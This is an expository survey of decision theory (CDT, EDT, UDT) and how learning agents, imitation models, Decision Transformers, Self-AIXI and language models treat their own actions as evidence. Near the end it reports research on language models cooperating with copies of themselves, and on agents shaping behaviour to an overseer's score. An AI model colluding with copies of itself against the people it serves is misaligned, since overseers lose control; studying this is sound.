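In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against separating them in this way. Philosophers usually describe what an agent believes when she chooses and which acts are available, and then ask what she should do. Demski calls such a description a decision-point. A decision procedure is a function that gives an act for each decision-point. A decision problem is a test of a procedure, defined formally as a function from procedures to worlds, possibly with some randomness. It can apply the procedure to several decision-points, including ones that a predictor only imagines, but it cannot depend on how the procedure works inside.

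Demski calls a problem *observation-calibrated* for a procedure if, when that procedure is in the problem, the agent's probabilities at each decision-point equal the true probabilities given what she observes there. The condition does not apply to observations with probability zero.

The Smoking Lesion, a version of the smoking case, fails this test for CDT. Suppose that half the population has a lesion, and that 99% of those with it and 1% of those without it get cancer. The agent believes that nearly all smokers have the lesion, so she believes that nearly all of them get cancer. But CDT recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it, whether or not they have the lesion. If everyone enjoys it and follows CDT, everyone smokes, and only 50% of smokers get cancer. A CDT agent who knows this must either disbelieve the statistics or think that they do not apply to her.

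Transparent Newcomb meets the condition because it does not give the agent a false belief, though a CDT agent may rarely or never face the choice in the story. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she sees a full box 1% of the time, and whenever the box looks full, it is. If the predictor is perfect, she never sees a full box, so the condition does not apply.

One could repair the Smoking Lesion by supposing that only people with the lesion enjoy smoking. CDT agents with the lesion would then smoke and the others would not, which would match the statistics. But Eells's tickle defence would then apply. An agent who notices her craving learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking, so EDT recommends smoking too. The two theories disagree only if she does not know what she enjoys. Yudkowsky and Soares construct such a case, in which FDT recommends smoking, but they call the problem "badly confused"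 and advise philosophers to abandon it. *Did EDT get it right all along?* argues for the minority view that abstaining is correct in problems of this kind.

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, but asked what a partly rational agent should do if she lacks self-knowledge. Demski replies that a designer would not give an agent flaws on purpose. He adds that even an agent that cannot observe its own desires could learn from experience how it behaves, and he thinks this is enough for the tickle defence. This is a reasonable answer for someone designing an agent, but a person asking for advice may still lack self-knowledge, and Lewis's question applies to her.

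The tickle defence does not help EDT in every case. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in just two situations: if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying, even if she knows her own desires perfectly. But paying has no effect on the termites. If the probability of termites is t, people who would pay lose an average of 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t), and people who would refuse lose an average of only 1,000,000t. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing.

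Demski also considers a stricter condition, *subjective-state calibration*, which covers the decision-points that a predictor only imagines. Transparent Newcomb fails it because the imagined agent believes she sees a full box when there may be no such box. Letting her believe only that the box *appears* full and that she may be part of a prediction repairs the problem. She might then take one box even under CDT. Suppose the predictor is perfect and she cares about what the real agent wins. One-boxing gains the real agent $999,000 if she is imaginary, and two-boxing gains her $1,000 if she is real. She should take one box if her credence that she is imaginary is above 0.001.

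Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems, though he allows that the two conditions may be equally general. If one also judges procedures by their average results in a problem, UDT is optimal, because it chooses the policy with the best average. But judging by averages repeats the argument from riches, which CDT's defenders reject.

For this reason Demski gives a further argument, about what makes something a single agent. An agent's decisions normally serve shared purposes, as a heart and teeth serve one animal, and good advice should not set them against one another. An agent who takes both boxes after seeing that the large one is full undermines what she would have wanted before she looked. The argument supports UDT only if her purposes stay the same after she looks, and Demski allows that they may not. If she cares only about the world she finds herself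 in, what she sees can change her purposes, and she may then reasonably update.

### Where the prior comes from

Demski admits that UDT has a disadvantage that CDT and EDT avoid. CDT and EDT require only the agent's beliefs when she chooses and, for CDT, the causal relations. UDT also requires a prior for scoring policies, and a decision problem does not supply one.

In Counterfactual Mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided she would have paid on tails. With a fair coin, the policy of paying gains 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average. If the chance of heads is only 0.1%, the policy loses about $90 on average. Once she has seen the coin land tails, her credence in tails is 1 in both cases. Under UDT, she should still pay in the first case and refuse in the second, so UDT must use the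 probability that heads had before the toss. Under CDT and EDT, she should refuse in both.

This drawback is small for an agent that already has a prior, such as AIXI. But Demski regards the question of what prior a real agent should have, including which mathematical truths it should contain, as one of the main philosophical questions for UDT. Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, with "even" for heads and "odd" for tails. If the digit is odd and the prior contains all of mathematics, "even" has probability zero and the agent should refuse to pay. If the prior leaves the digit open, "even" may have a probability of one half and the agent should pay. Demski suggests that an agent could keep its prior alongside its current beliefs and have both available when it chooses, but this does not settle how much mathematics the prior should contain.

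## Should an AI system treat its own actions as evidence or as interventions?

An AI system can treat its own actions as evidence, as EDT does, and change its credence in anything that normally goes with them. Or it can treat them as interventions, as CDT does, and change only its credence in what they cause. Most systems that learn from rewards never face this choice, because their designers leave the agent out of the world it models.

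### Where reinforcement learning draws the line

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, and its situation may change. Anything the agent cannot change at will usually counts as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, since the robot can choose what voltage to send to a motor but not whether the wheel turns. It also includes the calculation of the reward, even if that happens inside the robot, because an agent that could set its own reward would have no task to learn.

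The line between an agent and its environment marks the limit of what the agent controls, not of what it knows. An agent can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it. Designers can draw the line in different places. For example, they could define a driver's actions as muscle twitches, pedal movements or choices of where to go.

This division resembles Savage's, but "state" means something different. In reinforcement learning, a state is the agent's present situation, which its earlier actions may have brought about. Savage's states correspond to the rule that gives the probability of each reward and each new situation, given the present situation and action. The agent may not know this rule and cannot change it.

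The assumption that an outcome's probability depends only on the situation and the action fails if the environment responds to the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent whose policy is to take one box nearly always finds the million. An agent that normally takes both boxes but takes one on a whim will probably find nothing. The situation and the action are the same in both cases, but the probability of finding the million is different.

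Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, study environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, and propose measuring this ability by testing agents in a range of them. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, think problems like Newcomb's are fairly common. For example, employers predict whether their employees will be trustworthy, and are often right more than half the time. Someone predicting what an AI system will do might even have its source code.

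### An imitator that learns from its own actions

Designers cannot so easily leave the agent out of the model if the system acts by making predictions. A language model learns to predict text, then writes by predicting each word from the text so far, including its own earlier words. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, argue that such a system can mistake its own actions for evidence about the world, which they call self-delusion. They imagine a fast-food AI that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, and each time it agrees that the menu has tacos, but when he asks again it again says there are cheeseburgers.

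Their main example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns by watching an expert who knows where the prize is. In the original example the expert always opens the box with the prize, but suppose he does so 90% of the time. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and it opens the left box.

Before it acts, its credence that the prize is on the left is 0.5. If it treats its own action as it would treat the expert's, its new credence is

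P(prize left | opens left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

If the system had opened the box on the right, it would have become equally confident that the prize was there. It would expect to win 90% of the time, although it is only guessing.

To treat the action as an intervention, the model replaces the expert's probabilities of opening the left box, 0.9 and 0.1, with a single probability that does not depend on where the prize is. With 0.5, for example, the calculation becomes

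P(prize left | intervention: opens left) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

Any other probability above zero would also cancel out and give 0.5. The model still learns from what it finds in the box, but not from having opened it. In Ortega and colleagues' version, where the expert is never wrong, the first calculation would give 1 and the second would still give 0.5.

The model needs information about what causes what, because frequencies alone do not show whether an action is a cause or an effect. If someone always puts the prize in the left box after seeing the model choose that box, the model should assign probability 1 to the prize being there once it opens the box, even if it treats its action as an intervention. Treating actions as evidence and treating them as interventions also give the same result if the model has access to everything that guided the expert's choice.

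In the two-box example, looking inside corrects the model's mistake immediately, but the mistake can last much longer when results are less clear. Ortega and colleagues tested a model on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The model imitated an expert who pulled the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1.

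Suppose the model first pulls the third arm and wins nothing. The best arm fails a third as often as any other, so this result should cut the odds that the third arm is best, relative to any one other arm, to a third of what they were. But if the model also treats its own pull as evidence, it multiplies those odds by 6, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one. Together, the two changes double the odds, so the model's credence that the third arm is best rises from 0.2 to 0.33, when it should have fallen to 0.08.

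When actions were treated as evidence, the model settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of three 20-round runs. When actions were treated as interventions, it was choosing mostly the best arm by the end of all three runs. Six runs are too few to show how often the model goes wrong, but the calculation above explains why losing does not stop it from repeating a bad choice.

### Teaching a model to ignore its own actions

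A model that knows how the expert's choices depend on the hidden facts can apply the remedy directly. At each step, it picks a guess about those facts at random, in proportion to its credences, and does what the expert would do if the guess were right. It then updates only on the result. This method is called Thompson sampling, and Ortega and colleagues say its choices converge to the expert's under broad conditions.

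A neural network trained to predict sequences has no separate list of hidden facts. For such systems they propose what they call counterfactual teaching:

1. The model predicts what the expert would do next.
2. It chooses its own action at random according to that prediction.
3. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what he would have done.
4. The trainer adjusts the model's prediction towards the expert's action, but the interaction continues from the model's own action.

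The model's actions are now its own guesses, so they carry no information about the hidden facts, and the model learns to infer nothing from them. It learns to predict the environment's responses in the ordinary way.

The drawback is that an expert must be available throughout training, because a recording cannot replace him. If the model opens a different box from the one in the recording, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Another recording might begin with the model's choice but come from a case where the prize was somewhere else. More recordings do not solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues described as open in 2021.

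A language model learns from writers who had information that the model lacks. When it continues a text, it may treat its own words as evidence of what such a writer knew. This matters little if the user's words make the relevant facts clear, but much more if they leave those facts open. Training the model on its own output can also reinforce its mistakes.

An EDT agent with accurate beliefs would get the prize example right, as a CDT agent would. It would know that it had chosen without seeing the prize, so its credence that the prize is on the left, given that it opens the left box, would be 0.5. The error comes from applying the expert's success rate to an agent that lacks the expert's information. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor's success rate may well apply to the agent. A system that always treats its actions as interventions would avoid the false evidence about the prize,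 but it would also ignore real evidence about the prediction.

### Asking for a high reward

A similar mistake can arise when a system learns from recordings of actions, each labelled with the reward it earned. The system learns to predict the actions from the label. To use it, someone enters a high reward as the label, and the system takes the actions that usually went with high rewards. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, works this way.

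In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) show how the method fails if rewards depend on luck. Suppose one action earns 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 10. Only the first action can earn 100, so a model asked for 100 will take it and earn 1 on average. The rewards of 100 in its training data depended on both the action and luck, but the model controls only the action. Ortega and colleagues similarly argue that choosing a goal is itself an action, so a model that treats the goal as an observation will draw false conclusions about the hidden facts.

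In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, one slot-machine arm pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the people who made the recordings pulled the better arm only 10% of the time. Wins on the better arm make up 9% of the recordings (0.1 × 0.9), and so do wins on the worse arm (0.9 × 0.1). A model asked for a win therefore pulls each arm half the time and wins 50% of its games, when it could win 90% by always pulling the better arm.

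Their remedy replaces the reward label with a code that the system learns. The code may contain information about the actions in a recording, but once the history and the present action are known, it must contain no further information about the next reward or the next situation. (Formally, the mutual information between the code and each of these, given the history and the present action, must be zero.) The system also learns the average reward for each code. To act, it samples many codes and follows the one with the highest average. In the first example, a code can distinguish the two actions but not good luck from bad, so the actions average 1 and 10, and the system takes the sure 10.

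Yang and colleagues prove that the system will then earn, on average, the reward it expects from a code, provided that training works perfectly and each action has the same effects in the environment as in the recordings. In their experiments with two-armed slot machines, the system learned from 1,000 pulls and came close to the best possible result in every version. It also did better than the Decision Transformer at crossing a slippery frozen lake, especially when the recordings showed poor play.

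Yang and colleagues describe this as separating what a policy can control from what it cannot. Their method counts as luck only what is still uncertain once the action is known. Suppose a system is trained on recordings of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers found the million. The action then predicts what is in the box, so the system would learn to expect $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, as EDT does. The method therefore defines control probabilistically, although Yang and colleagues describe it in causal terms.

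It would also make the mistake about the prize. The expert's recordings show a 90% success rate for each box, and the system would expect the same rate for itself. The proof does not cover this case, because opening a box has different results for someone who knows where the prize is and someone who doesn't.

### EDT and CDT over many steps

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to agents that act repeatedly. In their model, a hidden fact can influence both what the agent observes and what it does. The agent has credences about the hidden fact and about its own future actions. It must give each possible action a nonzero probability to avoid dividing by zero.

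To evaluate a policy, the agent considers each observation it might make next. It adds the utility of that observation to the value of continuing with the policy afterwards, and averages the results. The theories differ in the probabilities they use for the average:

- *Action-evidential* decision theory uses the probability of each observation given the history so far and the next action.
- *Policy-evidential* decision theory uses its probability given the history and the whole policy that the agent will follow from now on.
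- *Sequential causal* decision theory uses its probability given the history and an intervention that sets the next action.

There is only one causal version because intervening on the agent's whole future policy gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on its next action alone. The probabilities are the same because an intervention provides no evidence about the hidden fact.

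The two evidential versions disagree about how bad it is to look into the opaque box before choosing. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the box is equally likely to be full or empty. Both kinds of agent know that if they look, they will take both boxes. An action-evidential agent doesn't treat looking as evidence about the contents, so it assigns looking a value of $501,000, the average of $1,000 and $1,001,000. A policy-evidential agent treats its plan to look and then take both as evidence that the box is empty, so it assigns that plan a value of $11,000. Both assign a value of $990,000 to taking one box without looking. The action-evidential agent would therefore pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, and the policy-evidential agent up to $979,000. A CDT agent will take both boxes in either case and doesn't mind whether it looks.

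In another variant, the agent can pay $300,000 before the forecast for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs because the contract causes the predictor to forecast one box. This leaves the agent with $700,000 after paying for the contract, compared with the $501,000 it expects without it. Both evidential agents refuse because they expect $990,000 without the contract.

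A third example replaces the gene in the smoking case with a parasite that makes people want to pet kittens. Half of agents have it. An agent can pay 4 for a doctor to remove the parasite, or skip the doctor and lose 10 if it is infected. If it skips, it may meet a kitten. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, because refusing would be evidence of good health. A policy-evidential agent counts this refusal as evidence even before it meets a kitten, so it values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and skips. An action-evidential agent doesn't count the refusal as evidence until it meets a kitten, so it values skipping at about −4.3 and goes to the doctor.

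However, this result depends on an arbitrary feature of the model. An agent that meets no kitten still has to take a second action, which has no effect, and the model sets the probability that it follows the policy at only 0.5. Only infected agents fail to meet a kitten, so following the policy becomes extra evidence of health. If the probability of following the policy in that case were close to 1, a policy-evidential agent would value skipping at about −5.1 and go to the doctor too.

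All three theories, including the causal one, treat the agent's *past* actions as evidence about the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues treat a model's past actions as interventions, but they make a different assumption about whom the model describes. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's model accurately describes the agent itself, so if infected agents are more likely to pet kittens, an agent that remembers petting one has evidence about its health. Ortega and colleagues' model describes an expert who had information that the imitator lacks, so the imitator's past actions are not evidence of the same facts.

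The causal theory also requires someone to decide which uncertainty belongs to the hidden fact and which is chance. One can rewrite any of these models with no uncertainty about the hidden fact while keeping the probabilities of all the actions and observations the same. The evidential theories' recommendations don't change, but the causal theory's now match those of the action-evidential theory, because no uncertainty about the hidden fact remains for an intervention to hold fixed. This is the old problem of choosing the columns of the decision table, and Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for choosing them.

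They judge the theories by whether the agent gets the most utility. By this standard, CDT does badly in Newcomb's problem and EDT does badly in the parasite case, so they accept neither as a final answer. A two-boxer would reject the verdict on CDT for the same reason she rejects the argument from riches.

### Learning when rewards depend on the policy

An agent can also learn which actions work best without being given a decision theory. A value-based learner estimates the reward from each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested basic learners of this kind on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The learners learned the actions with the highest expected utility. The paper suggests using techniques from causal decision theory in situations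 where that is undesirable.

What a learner does in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the forecast matches the learner's action in 99% of rounds, the learner's estimates approach $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so it learns to take one. The predictor might instead know the learner's policy but not how its random choices will turn out. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the predictor then fills the box with probability p. Taking one box earns an average of $1,000,000p, and taking both earns $1,000 more. The learner therefore takes both more often, which lowers p and reduces the average payoff of each option. It ends up taking both boxes nearly every time and earning little more than $1,000 per round, although a policy of always taking one box would have earned $1,000,000.

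Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that a value-based learner can converge only to ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable, in their sense, if every action it might take is one of the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, when the predictor responds to the agent's policy, always taking one box is not ratifiable, so the learner cannot settle on it.

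Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists, though the learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus with the earlier payoffs, if Death knows the learner's policy but not its random choices, the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 0.45, which makes both cities score the same. A learner that takes the better-looking action except when it explores will keep switching between cities, because whichever one it favours soon looks worse. A learner that changes its probabilities gradually might settle near 0.45, as Skyrms's cautious agent does. But Bell and colleagues show that in some other problems a learner normally can't converge to a ratifiable policy, and therefore can't converge at all.

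These results assume that the agent learns a value for each action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes them as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly. It describes a working agent for slot-machine and Newcomb-like problems that considers a range of possible probabilities and plans for the lowest expected reward they allow. The agent's model of the world can include rewards that depend on its policy, so it does not have to treat the environment as fixed.

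Knowing an agent's decision theory is not enough to predict what it will do, because its behaviour also depends on how its reward is calculated. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximize its score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on expected utility, both the agent's decision theory and the overseer's guide the agent's behaviour. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem an overseer who accepts EDT sees which boxes the agent takes but not what is in them. She gives a score of 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both. The agent's action causes its score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. If she instead looks inside the boxes and gives a score equal to the money the agent receives, a CDT agent takes both.

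### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI, the ideal learner that stands outside every environment it considers, plans by searching possible sequences of actions. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI that predicts its own behaviour instead. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It works out how good each action would be if it behaved as predicted afterwards, and takes the best one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that this is arguably how people plan, since we make plans without knowing what strategy we will follow.

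Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. Their argument requires that the policies it considers include the one it actually follows, or it could not learn to predict itself correctly. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) repeats Wyeth's objection that the original proof relies on unjustified assumptions. It proposes that the agent sometimes act at random, and proves without those assumptions that its behaviour then becomes nearly optimal in the long run. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) likewise notes that Self-AIXI must explore enough to learn how its environment works.

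An agent that predicts its own actions need not treat them as evidence about anything else. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* points out that, on one definition of an action's value, Self-AIXI would follow a one-step-ahead version of CDT, not EDT. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, makes the related criticism that Self-AIXI keeps its hypotheses about itself separate from those about the environment, so it models itself, but not as part of the world. Meulemans and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions as part of the world.

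This makes a difference if the agent might be playing against a copy of itself. Take the prisoner's dilemma from before, where both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 that the other player runs the same program and will act as it does. Otherwise, the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the agent treats its action as evidence about the other player's, then

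V(cooperate) = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.8

V(defect) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.2

So the agent cooperates, as it would at any credence above 0.5 that the other player is a copy. An agent that assigns the other player the same probability of cooperating regardless of its own choice expects a payoff 1 higher from defecting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* concludes that agents that include themselves in their model of the world can cooperate in new ways with others like them.

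An agent with separate hypotheses could also learn to cooperate over many rounds if it noticed that the other player's moves always matched its own. It might then wrongly believe that its move causes the other player's, but it would predict the result correctly. As in Newcomb's problem, it could learn this only if both copies explored at the same times.

An agent that treats its own action as evidence about what its copy does is following evidential decision theory, so a causal decision theorist will object that one copy's choice does not cause the other's.

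### Testing language models

Copies of a language model may interact with one another, so researchers have begun to test how these models reason about Newcomb-like problems. In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about these problems. Some questions have an agreed answer and test whether a model understands the problem, while others cover points that decision theorists dispute. More capable models tended to give answers more favourable to evidential decision theory.

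A model's answers may also depend on how the prompt describes the two choices. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes prompts designed to make a model favour one box or two. The one-boxing prompt asks the model to answer as someone who trusts predictive systems and cares about long-term results. The two-boxing prompt describes someone who is sceptical of such systems and wants immediate rewards. But neither choice in Newcomb's problem delays the reward, and a two-boxer can trust the predictor completely. A model that follows these prompts may therefore be expressing patience or trust rather than a view about whether its choice is evidence.

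*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling models how similar they are to their partner can lead them to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models choose the same answers to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. One question asks whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy that moves second without seeing the first move. Another asks whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she faces the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem. A third describes a gene that causes both heart attacks and waking up late, and asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks. The paper classes this last question as one about attitudes, although nothing in the story suggests that waking up late causes heart attacks.

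Two models that answered at random would agree on about 34.1% of the questions, so an agreement rate of 60% would be only about 26 percentage points above chance. Even a high rate would not by itself give a model reason to cooperate. With the payoffs above, an EDT agent should cooperate if it expects the other player to match its move more than 75% of the time, whichever move it makes. But if two models choose independently and each defects 90% of the time, their moves will match in 82% of games because both usually defect. Neither model's choice is evidence about the other's, so each would still do better by defecting, even according to EDT.
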